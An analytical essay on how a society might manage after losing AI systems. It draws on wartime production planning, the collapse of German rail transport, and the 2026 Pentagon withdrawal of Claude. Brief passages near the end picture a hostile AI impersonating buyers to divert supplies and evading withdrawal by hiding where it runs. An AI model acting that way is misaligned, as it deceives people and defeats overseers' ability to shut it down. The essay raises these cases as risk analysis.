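Rationing three metals was meant to restrain demand for everything else. A tank maker with metal for ten tanks would not order engines and tyres for thirteen, or hire workers to assemble them. The agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943, when the Board expected a supply of only 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, possibly to keep the mills under pressure.

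The Board also had much less to do under the plan than under the scheme it replaced. Agencies chose among their contractors, and contractors divided the metal among their suppliers, so the people making each decision knew something about the work.

### Did the plan make much difference?

Historians have often given the plan much of the credit for American war production. Losman and colleagues call it very workable and say it resolved most materials problems by the end of 1943. Munitions output, at constant prices, rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943.

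Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan came too late to explain this. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. They also tested when the output trend changed for aircraft, ships, guns and other munitions. For most types, output growth sped up in January 1942, straight after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan was in operation.

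By then the shortage of metal was also nearly over. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, because orders were falling. In the third quarter the agencies handed on only 93% of the carbon steel the Board had allotted them, which suggests that steel was no longer desperately short. The office that allocated aluminium parts to aircraft makers seems to have ignored the plan for a while. It kept what one history calls a "double set of books", overstating its needs and then not cutting production when it received less.

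The plan might still have helped firms use metal and labour better. In the merchant shipyards, which used a lot of steel, output per hour rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its first peak. The plan could have contributed at most that 12% there, and long production runs probably account for much of it.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the mobilisation was more like the California gold rush of 1849 than central planning. The government offered good prices and paid for factories, and firms and workers hurried to take advantage. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942. One explosives project in Indiana drew so many job seekers that a town of 800 people grew to more than 15,000.

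The dates are convincing evidence against the plan's reputation, but weaker evidence for the gold rush account. By July 1943 the government had stopped civilian car production, financed most of the new aircraft plants and decided which weapons to buy. It had also frozen a wide range of prices at their March 1942 levels, so they could not move freely to direct materials to their best use. Even the overloaded priority system had put military orders ahead of consumer goods.

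Some of the government's choices were also poor. Navy planners assumed that the Allies would quickly capture working ports and ordered too few landing craft, according to Econlib's account of Alexander Field's book on the war economy. But a free market could hardly have done better, since only governments were buying landing craft.

This history is fairly encouraging for a society that had lost its AI. The Americans managed their steepest increase in output with a bad allocation system, so a country might not need a brilliant plan to recover. But firms could respond to the government's offers only because banks, railways and telephones worked. The Controlled Materials Plan also took eight months to go from announcement to full operation, even though it needed nothing more advanced than paper. One reason may have been the difficulty of finding staff, which is the subject of almost all of Eberstadt's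 files.

### Germany after the railways failed

When German officials set out to replace the ball bearings lost at Schweinfurt, they could still send machine tools to new sites and bearings to the factories that needed them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no serious decline in the railways' ability to carry traffic before September 1944. Germany had entered the war with an excellent rail network and more track than it needed. Canals and rivers carried another 21% to 26% of freight, while commercial road haulage carried less than 3%.

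In September and October 1944 Allied bombers began attacking bridges, canals and marshalling yards (where railway workers sort wagons into trains) far more heavily than before. The number of wagons that the railways loaded each week fell by three quarters in just over six months:

| Week | Wagons loaded |
|---|---|
| Ending 19 August 1944 | about 900,000 |
| Last week of October | 700,000 |
| Ending 23 December | 550,000 |
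| Ending 3 March 1945 | 214,000 |

After that the disorder was too great for anyone to keep useful figures.

Manufactured parts suffered first, because a single wagon of gears has to pass through the rail yards, while a full trainload of coal can go straight from the mine to a power station. Even so, total industrial output held up fairly well until November, and production of tanks and other armoured vehicles did not peak until December, at 1,854. Output then fell sharply in nearly every industry and kept falling until the war ended.

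Most of Germany's coal problem began in the Ruhr, the mining and steel district in the west. The Ruhr's main railway division supplied 21,400 coal wagons a day at the start of 1944. That fell to 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945, and in February almost nothing could leave the district. The locomotives ran on coal, so each missed delivery made the next one harder. Railway officials seized coal meant for customers, but the railway's own stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to less than five in February.

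*The Wages of Destruction*, by the historian Adam Tooze, describes the effect on factories. By January 1945, deliveries of hard coal from the Ruhr had fallen short by 36.5 million tons, at least six weeks of normal consumption. Production at a large maker of electrical transformers in Mannheim fell 80% for lack of coal, and BMW's works in Munich closed. Some German industries still had generous stocks of steel when the war ended.

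The bombing survey calls the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Mierzejewski (2007), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, also stresses how much German industry depended on timely distribution. Tooze agrees that cutting off the Ruhr brought production to a halt, but argues that the economy was already breaking down because of inflation. The government had paid for the war partly by creating money, and people had less and less to spend it on. Wages stopped motivating workers, and firms put their profits into raw materials and machinery they expected to keep their value. By the end of the war, the black market made up at least a tenth of household consumption.

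Germany was also losing territory, which accounts for almost a third of the fall in its steel production between July and December 1944, and the attacks on oil and cities continued throughout. Nobody can say exactly how much of the collapse was due to the railways, but it is hard to see how factories in Munich or Mannheim could have kept going without coal.

Japan had a similar experience with aircraft. In Broadberry and Harrison, the economist Tetsuji Okazaki examines Mitsubishi's aircraft works in Nagoya. One of its plants went from four outside parts suppliers in 1937 to 204 in 1944, which made a huge increase in production possible. Production collapsed after bombing and an earthquake destroyed much of the supplier network.

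### Losing a product and losing the network

A country that loses a product can use its network of suppliers, transport and payments to replace it. If it loses the network, replacing anything takes longer, and so does repairing the network. It also can't hold out as long, because stocks are of little use if nobody can move them. The German factories with plenty of steel, for example, could not lend it to those that had run out.

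Moderate damage to a network can be enough to stop production. Suppose that a machine needs 20 parts from different suppliers, and that each part arrives on time with probability q. If the deliveries are independent and the factory has no spare stock, the chance that it can build the machine on time is

q²⁰.

The chance is 82% when q is 99%, but only 12% when q is 90%. Stocks delay the effect, which is probably why German tank production peaked three months after the heavy raids began. Splitting production among many small sites protected German factories from bombs, but it also gave the railways more parts to move.

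But Olson's theory of substitution also applies to networks. Lorries can replace trains, and cheques can replace card payments. Losing a network is most dangerous when its substitutes fail with it. Germany had few substitutes for its railways, because the Allies blocked the canals at about the same time and the country had little road haulage.

### AI's place in coordination

An AI system that writes advertisements or reads scans is more like the ball bearings, while one that chooses suppliers, assigns lorries or releases payments is part of the network. Losing the second kind would still do less damage than bombs did in Germany, because the lorries, roads and warehouses would be intact, as if a railway had lost its dispatchers and timetables but kept its trains. People could run a smaller service while they worked out a better one.

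Regulators' surveys of British financial firms provide some evidence of how far AI has entered coordination. Shelby reports that firms have begun to use AI in lending decisions, trading and transaction monitoring. In the regulators' 2024 survey, most uses involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous, and about a sixth relied on general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots. Those figures are two years old, and dependence has probably grown since.

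A bank that lost the AI it used to check payments for fraud could keep making payments by letting small ones through unchecked and having its staff review the large ones. Fraud would rise and some customers would wait, but wages would still arrive. This is the kind of adjustment Olson had in mind, and the bank could make it within days if it had set the limits beforehand.

The gradual, unnoticed errors that Shelby warns about would be harder to cope with. A purchasing system that slowly began to order the wrong parts could disrupt hundreds of factories before anyone found the cause.

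Officials might also not know where AI was in use. Shelby notes that the teams responsible for AI and those responsible for keeping services running rarely share a list of the systems they oversee. In 1942 the War Production Board similarly did not know what particular firms could produce. British authorities can now supervise the outside suppliers that the financial system most depends on. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority began a review that raised the issue of the industry's reliance on a few dominant providers of AI infrastructure.

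Software may be where losing AI would most hinder recovery, much as a coal shortage would slow the railways that delivered coal. Engineers would have to install and repair whatever replaced a failed system, and computing firms use AI far more than most businesses do, according to the Census Bureau. If engineers relied on the AI that had failed, they would work more slowly just when they were most needed, although most learned to program before these tools existed.

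The national surveys count who uses AI but not what they use it for, so they are less useful for judging how far freight, purchasing and government depend on it. The Pentagon's change of AI supplier shows that AI's role in government is important enough to dispute, but a ministry that drafts its memos with AI could still allocate fuel without it. On this evidence, AI in late 2026 is probably more like the bearings, which could be substituted, than the railway, which was needed to organise the substitution. That could change quickly if firms began to let AI systems place orders with one another and kept no staff who could do it instead.

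### Telephones, paper and prices

Optimists can reply that people coordinated whole economies before computers existed, using telephones, paper records, prices and their own initiative. All of these still exist in some form, so a society that lost AI would return to older methods of coordination.

The Controlled Materials Plan is some evidence that people could organise a response without AI, since it tracked metal through long chains of suppliers on paper. But it was slow to set up. The firms using it also already had clerks, filing systems and people who knew which suppliers to call, whereas a modern firm may have no printed list of its suppliers.

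The older methods also handle fewer transactions. Suppose a medical wholesaler's AI processes 20,000 orders a day and a clerk can take 80 by telephone. Fifty clerks could handle 4,000 orders, a fifth of the usual number. Patients need not suffer if no more than a fifth of the orders are urgent, but every hospital will have a reason to call its order urgent, just as every official in 1941 had a reason to mark a contract A-1.

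The wholesaler could avoid this by copying the Controlled Materials Plan. It could give each hospital a fixed quantity, based on what it used last year, and let its staff decide what mattered most. The clerks would not have to judge anyone's claims, but they would need a record of last year's deliveries that they could read without the AI.

Prices can direct supplies without a planner or a telephone call. During the war the American government paid copper producers an extra 17 cents a pound for output above their quotas. In 1943 this brought in about 21% of the country's copper for slightly under $25 million. Losman and colleagues cite an estimate that raising the price of all copper instead would have cost $137.6 million. The government did not have to find out which mines could yield more, because the producers already knew.

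However, a higher price does little for a hospital that needs oxygen the same day, and it works only if buyers can pay and sellers want the money. Germany's planners discovered in 1944 how much they had relied on a sound currency. A failure of the payment system would have a similar effect at first, because suppliers unsure of being paid may keep their stock. Governments also tend to control prices in an emergency, as the American government did in 1942, and then they need another way to ration goods.

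Local initiative is valuable too, but people do not always use it for the common good. In 2020, military logisticians working inside vaccine factories could report a missing part the same day. In wartime Germany, couriers rode with shipments of tanks so that they could get off when a train stopped and report where it was. The army then knew where its tanks were stuck, but the line still had to be repaired. German manufacturers, however, used their initiative to hoard steel throughout the war.

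A hostile AI would make all of these methods harder to use. Clerks taking orders by telephone would have to assume that callers were real, and an AI that could imitate a hospital's purchasing manager might divert supplies or tie up the line with false orders. The threat of prison helped to prevent fraud with wartime ration tickets, but it would not deter an AI. Staff could call each person back on a number from a printed list, but that would roughly double the calls when the clerks were already handling only a fifth of the orders.

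## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn at short notice

No country has yet had to manage without AI, but governments have withdrawn particular AI systems from people who were using them. The most informative case began in February 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within six months. They took a little over seven months to stop.

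### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

Claude reached the military's classified networks in late 2024, before any rival. By February 2026 those networks had only one other large generative model, which was well behind the best. Anthropic led partly because, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest share of the computing in the Pentagon's joint cloud programme.

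Claude's main job was to sort through intelligence reports, find patterns in them and summarise the results. Much of this happened inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September. During the war with Iran the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News, and AI was doing analysis that used to take days. People still made the decisions. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat on top of existing software, much like a chatbot, and could not fire anything.

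Senior Pentagon officials seem to have noticed their dependence on Claude almost by accident. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, began to wonder what would happen if the model refused a request during the next operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts that Michael took this concern to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and that the leadership realised it was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". The Pentagon did not know how dependent it was, and was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Claude.

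Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

### Why the estimates differed so much

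People who knew the systems disagreed about how hard they would be to replace. Defense One's sources expected the military to wait at least three months for an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and thought replacing everything Claude did could take a year or more. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) conceded the change would be massively disruptive. But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple.

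Estimates of how long a replacement would take differed because they covered different parts of the job. Installing a new model takes minutes, but security officials have to approve it first, and Kahn said that even Microsoft Office took months to get approved. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months. Engineers also had to reconnect the data that fed the old model and check that the new one gave acceptable answers.

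Users then had to get used to the new model. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and experienced users learn which answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones. The quality of work could therefore drop for a while even if the new model was as good as Claude, particularly for the people who had relied on Claude most.

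Some of the software would need rebuilding too. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Maven contained many prompts and workflows (sequences of automated steps) that engineers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Programs that a model helped to write remain after the model is turned off. That was only a nuisance in this case, but if officials believed an AI was misaligned, they would have to inspect everything it had written, and they might not know where all of it was.

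### The deadline slips

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, turned Hegseth's announcement into a formal order, and then reissued it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced how the deadline moved:

| Order | Issued | Claude to be gone by |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
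| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September |

The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, a memo of less than a page, on 21 May, after more than a quarter of the 180 days in Davies's second memo had passed. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, giving them until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove the products, so that officials would have four weeks for the paperwork.

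Finding every use was hard because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor might buy a program without knowing that it sent requests to Claude. The lawyer Franklin Turner told Reuters that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, and he expected a flurry of requests for exemptions. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Davies had allowed units to keep Claude for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists", if they submitted a plan for managing the risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* adds that only Davies could approve an exemption.

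The government also wanted Anthropic's help during the phase-out. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful. A threat like that, which might work on a company, would have no effect on a hostile AI.

### Users who did not want to switch

Many users thought the order was a mistake. Reuters found that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and that some developers did not want to lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official said people were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

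Anyone who expected a settlement had reason to delay, since they would otherwise do the work twice. Officials trying to withdraw a misaligned AI could face the same problem if the evidence of misalignment was disputed. Staff who thought the alarm was false would put off replacing the system, and the people most attached to it would also know best how to replace it.

Some staff went back to older methods. In some cases they used Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had been doing, such as searching large datasets. This is a small example of a working fallback. The staff still knew how to do the job, though Saunders said they were less productive without the tools.

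Resistance to replacing Claude may have faded. In early March the Pentagon began asking 25 heavy AI users across five regional commands to try models from OpenAI, Google and others. In The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story from May, a senior official said that some had expected to prefer Claude but that they had objected less than the department feared. The models answered the same prompts differently, and users got better results by adapting their prompts to each one. The official was defending the department's policy and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence that the rival models were as good as Claude.

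### When Claude was actually gone

The Pentagon had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, along with Anthropic's, but it still needed time to bring their models onto classified networks. On 17 March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 1 May, nine weeks after the order, the department signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on those networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). Approval was also slow for unclassified work. An OpenAI product was added to the approved tools on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

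Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* covers a late August interview in which Michael had already put the figure at over 90%. Either the last tenth was going very slowly or both figures were rough. It is also unclear what Michael was counting. If he was counting systems, the remaining tenth could have included the ones that were hardest to do without.

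The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's story, 정 (2026) says that the Pentagon stopped about two months later than planned because Claude was part of so many systems. The original target was the end of August, so the delay was closer to five weeks.

The claim that Maven moved early relies on Michael's statement, and he had a reason to make the change sound easy. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court and wanted to show it could do without the company. If "months ago" meant at least two months, Maven changed models within about four and a half months of the order.

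### What the Pentagon's seven months measured

Optimists can fairly point out that the military replaced a tool it had called indispensable while fighting a war, and took much less time than the more pessimistic estimates predicted. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster.

The Pentagon kept using Claude until the replacements were ready, so the seven months measure R, the time replacement takes, and provide almost no evidence about H, the time a society can manage in the meantime. If Claude had stopped working on 27 February, analysts would have had no comparable model on their classified networks for at least two months, judging by the date of the new agreements. They would probably have coped by looking at fewer targets and reading fewer reports. It is impossible to say whether that would have led to more deaths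 or fewer.

Pessimists can find support here too. Davies called Anthropic's AI "an unacceptable supply chain risk" in the first memo, yet the military went on using it to help choose targets, as one would expect if dependence made officials reluctant to switch a system off. But the officials feared that Anthropic might one day restrict Claude or tamper with it. They did not think Claude was already working against them, and the second memo did not repeat the phrase about unacceptable risk. Officials who believed that an AI was trying to seize power would surely have accepted more disruption to get rid of it sooner.

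The new models did not restore everything, at least on the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, rather than the models on it. A replacement as capable as the original can still be much less useful until people connect it to their other tools.

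Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He wanted several suppliers on identical terms, which would protect the military if one of them withdrew its model or fell behind.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The American government stopped the use of two other Anthropic models much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw it and the closely related Mythos 5. Both were available again on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the episode as a sign that the government now licenses powerful models in practice.

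Customers lost the models for 19 days, but they had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before that. Hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around it or let a skill lapse in that time, and they could go back to what they had used the week before. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence about how well people adapt. It is better evidence that governments can act within days when almost nobody depends on a system yet. The Pentagon gave itself six months to withdraw a model it had used for over a year. Dependence probably explains some of the difference, though the two orders also had different purposes and legal grounds.

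### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. If Y is average output, the estimated effect of the ban is

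(Y in Italy after − Y in Italy before) − (Y elsewhere after − Y elsewhere before).

Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that affected programmers everywhere, such as a public holiday. The method works only if, without the withdrawal, Italian output would have changed in the same way as output elsewhere.

Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered just over 8,000 users. It found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, so the recovery may have come partly from people who had regained access to ChatGPT. The fall and recovery seemed to show dependence followed by rapid adaptation, and people still cite them as evidence of it.

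Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), does not support that reading. It covers more than 36,000 users, measures both the quality and quantity of their code, and separates programmers by experience. It no longer shows a general collapse. Less experienced users in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. One possible reason is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, whereas experts knew which simple tasks they could safely give it.

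The later result should replace the earlier one because it comes from a much larger sample and an average over all programmers would hide effects that run in opposite directions. But it describes 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and often wrong about code. Programmers who now hand whole projects to AI agents would lose far more if the agents disappeared, and the beginners among them might not do better without AI.

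### How mild these tests were

| System withdrawn | How long users had had it | How long they lost it | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | Just over a year on classified networks | Still withdrawn | Rival models, some manual work |
| Claude Fable 5 | Three days | 19 days | Older models |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four months | About four weeks | Their own skills, ways round the block |

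In each case, people lost one company's product, but other AI companies kept operating or people could get round the ban. They were like a country that loses one rubber supplier and can buy from another. American tyre makers did not have that option in 1942, and neither would a government that distrusted how all the leading models were trained.

The users had also learned their jobs without the system they lost. A military analyst who had worked with Claude since late 2024 had gone at most a year or so without much practice, whereas the Finnish accountants who struggled to calculate depreciation by hand had relied on their software for more than ten years. Withdrawals in 2026 can show how workers cope when they have used their old skills recently, but a similar order in 2036 might affect offices where nobody has ever done the work unaided.

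None of the systems resisted being withdrawn. Claude did not hide copies of itself in a contractor's software, argue for an exemption or sabotage the models that replaced it. Even so, the Pentagon needed months to find out where Claude was running, and had to rely largely on contractors to report their own use. An AI that wanted to remain in place during those months would only have needed to keep its use from being reported.

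## How long substitution takes and whether the famous cases are typical

The Pentagon could keep using Claude until its replacements were ready, but a government that had to switch off an AI system at once would have to manage without it in the meantime. The famous cases suggest how long that period might last, if they are typical of what happens when a country urgently needs something new.

### How long the three main efforts took

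The first usable unit makes the news, but a country has enough of the product only after the ramp-up.

| Effort | Head start | Decision to first unit | First unit to full rate | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New American aircraft plants, Second World War | Foreign orders from 1938, designs under way | 18 months | 13 months | Too late for 1942, in time for 1944 |
| General Motors ventilators, 2020 | A finished design, an empty plant, willing suppliers | 1 month | At most 4½ months | Mostly too late for the spring peak |
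| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Decades of research, trials already running | 7 months | About 9 months | Too late for the first year's deaths, in time to prevent many more |

The aircraft figures are averages. The ventilator ramp-up ends on the day General Motors filled its order, and the vaccine ramp-up ends in the month when the government had enough doses for everyone, because these are the closest available equivalents of full-rate production.

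General Motors was quickest because it had the least left to do. In all three cases, people had to rely on other measures while they waited, such as older factories, borrowed ventilators and staying at home. The same was true of rubber, where recovery took about two years.

These substitution times are encouraging for anything people can do without for a year or two, but if they couldn't go a week without a service, almost all the work of replacing it would have to be done before the service was lost.

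### How lost skill becomes lost time

An invented example shows how much the quality of a fallback matters. Suppose a region's hospitals need 60 units of intravenous fluid a day and hold 600 in stock. Managers then have to switch off the AI system that runs the plant making the fluid. Staff who have kept in practice can make 40 units a day by hand, and their daily output rises by 5 units after every ten days. Staff who are badly out of practice start at 20 units a day and improve at the same pace.

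| Days | Practised staff: daily output | Stock left at the end | Unpractised staff: daily output | Stock left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 40 | 400 | 20 | 200 |
| 11–20 | 45 | 250 | 25 | None from day 16 |
| 21–30 | 50 | 150 | 30 | None |
| 31–40 | 55 | 100 | 35 | None |

The practised staff reach 60 a day on day 41. By then they have fallen short by 500 units in total, which the stock covers. The unpractised staff don't reach that rate until day 81, and they fall short by 1,800 units. Their stock runs out on day 16, and the hospitals go without 1,200 units over the next two months.

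If g is the daily gap at the start, and output rises by s after every k days, the total shortfall is

k × g × (g + s) / 2s.

Doubling the gap from 20 to 40 makes the shortfall 3.6 times as large, because the gap is wider and also takes longer to close.

Faster learning helps little. If the unpractised staff improved twice as fast, gaining 10 at each step, their stock would run out on day 17 instead of day 16. Good emergency training, like the wartime courses for supervisors, speeds up learning, but only practice beforehand raises the starting level. Cutting demand helps more. If the hospitals could manage on 40 units a day by postponing operations, the unpractised staff would fall short by only 500 units in total, which the stock could cover. This is Olson's remedy of giving up the less important uses, and it works only if the hospitals have uses they can give up.

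On day 15 no hospital in either case has missed a delivery, so an official might think both plants are coping. Kancs (2026) warns in *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* that armies can be misjudged in the same way, because a country with good stocks and slow replacement can look resilient early in a crisis and run short later. Services with nothing to store, such as electricity dispatch, would have no stocks to delay a shortage.

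### American planes and guns in 1917 and 1918

People looking for precedents find the ones others remember, and successes are easier to remember. Suppose half of all crash programmes succeed quickly, and writers recall 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Quick successes would then make up 75% of the cases they discuss. Successes are also better remembered within a single effort. Synthetic rubber is more famous than the guayule farms, and far more people have heard of Pfizer's vaccine than of the doses that Emergent ruined.

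America's industrial effort in the First World War is much less famous than its effort in the Second. The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. France soon asked for 4,500 American planes at the front in 1918, and in July Congress voted $640 million for aviation. *The War with Germany* (1919), by the army's chief statistician, Leonard Ayres, reports that only 667 of the 2,698 planes sent to the forward area for American airmen came from American factories. The share was even smaller for artillery. American troops used about 2,250 guns at the front, and little more than 100 of them were American.

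The United States already had the world's largest car industry when it entered the war. Car makers and other firms built more than 13,000 Liberty aircraft engines before the war ended in November 1918, using a design that engineers had started only in the spring of 1917. But the country had no comparable industry for building the planes themselves, and its factories had made only a few hundred in 1916.

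Experience in the Second World War suggests that American industry's pace in the First was normal. The average new aircraft plant in the 1940s took 31 months to reach full production. At that rate, a plant begun in April 1917 would have reached full production in November 1919, a year after the fighting stopped. American industry may have looked much faster in the Second World War largely because foreign customers had paid it to start earlier.

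American soldiers still had guns in 1918, because France and Britain supplied them. Kancs has a simple formula for this kind of help:

effective supply = domestic supply + A × foreign supply,

where A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the foreign supply a country can actually get. For AI models, A would be close to zero if all the leading ones had the same fault.

### Western shell production since 2022

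Artillery shells should be an easy test of how fast industry can increase production. The 155-millimetre shell, the NATO standard, is a forged steel body filled with explosive, and factories have made similar ones for over a century. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, demand was obvious and governments were willing to pay.

The American army set out to raise production of 155-millimeter shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 a month by October 2025. It was making 36,000 a month in March 2026, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). After four years, output had risen by about a quarter of the planned increase. Vandiver (2026) reports that the army had spent $4.5 billion on the shells by September 2025.

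The expected date for reaching the target kept moving back. In June 2025 officials expected to miss it by only a few months (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). A few weeks later they were aiming for spring 2026. Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed*, noted that output had been stuck at 40,000 a month for nearly a year. The inspector general's report gave no new date. The level of output is uncertain, since an army official had put it at 56,000 in February, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The two figures may measure different things, such as capacity and finished shells.

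Steel bodies were the bottleneck, and the biggest disappointment was a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, which cost the army $469 million. It was supposed to make 30,000 bodies a month, but by March 2026, about two years after opening, it had not made one that met the specification. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) explains that officials had accepted an unproven process because the equipment was already available. They called it a "high-risk, high reward" opportunity. The contractor was missing deadlines within seven months, and in August 2025 the army told it to stop work. Adapting machinery meant for an older shell, a form of conversion, was supposed to save time but wasted more than three years.

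The other three plants did better, but only one was meeting its target. One in Scranton, Pennsylvania, was making 15,000 shell bodies a month instead of 35,000 because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. The army expected the three to make a total of 71,000 a month by September 2026. It hoped to get another 20,000 from Mesquite, and 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028, almost seven years after the invasion.

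Coordination also seems to have been a weakness. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*, the GAO found in November that no single plan linked the Pentagon's munitions production and funding to its needs.

Europe started badly but has achieved more. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. By early 2024 it had delivered 330,000, mainly from existing stocks, and expected to reach 524,000 by the deadline, its foreign policy chief told reporters (Borrell, in *Informal Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)*). Borrell admitted that "we failed" to meet the spring deadline (Cyprus Mail, 2024), but deliveries passed 980,000 in November 2024.

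Production then grew quickly. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in 2025 that European capacity was six times what it had been two years earlier (Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*). By February 2026 it had passed two million shells a year, according to the EU's defence commissioner in Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). The expansion succeeded, but reaching that level took four years.

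The German manufacturer Rheinmetall contributed much to that growth, but its factory projects have had very different results. It broke ground for a factory at Unterlüß in February 2024 and began test production about 15 months later, Janes reports, slightly faster than the average American aircraft plant of the 1940s. The factory should reach 350,000 shells a year in 2027, according to UNN's *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів* (2026), so reaching that rate will have taken at least 35 months from groundbreaking. Rheinmetall's planned factory in Ukraine had made no shells after more than two and a half years and faced closure, GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026) reported in November.

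In July 2026 Rheinmetall (2026) aimed to make 1.5 million shells a year by 2030, but by late November it had lowered the target to about one million (Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026)). The company cut its sales forecast at the same time, so it may have been expecting fewer orders rather than having trouble building plants. Meanwhile, on 12 November, France told the arms maker KNDS to raise output at one plant from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029 (Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026)).

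Ukraine could keep firing during these delays partly because its allies had stocks to give away. The United States alone sent more than three million shells. A formula in Kancs (2025), in *European Defence Readiness*, gives an idea of how long it would take to make that many again:

rebuilding time = quantity needed / production rate + lead time.

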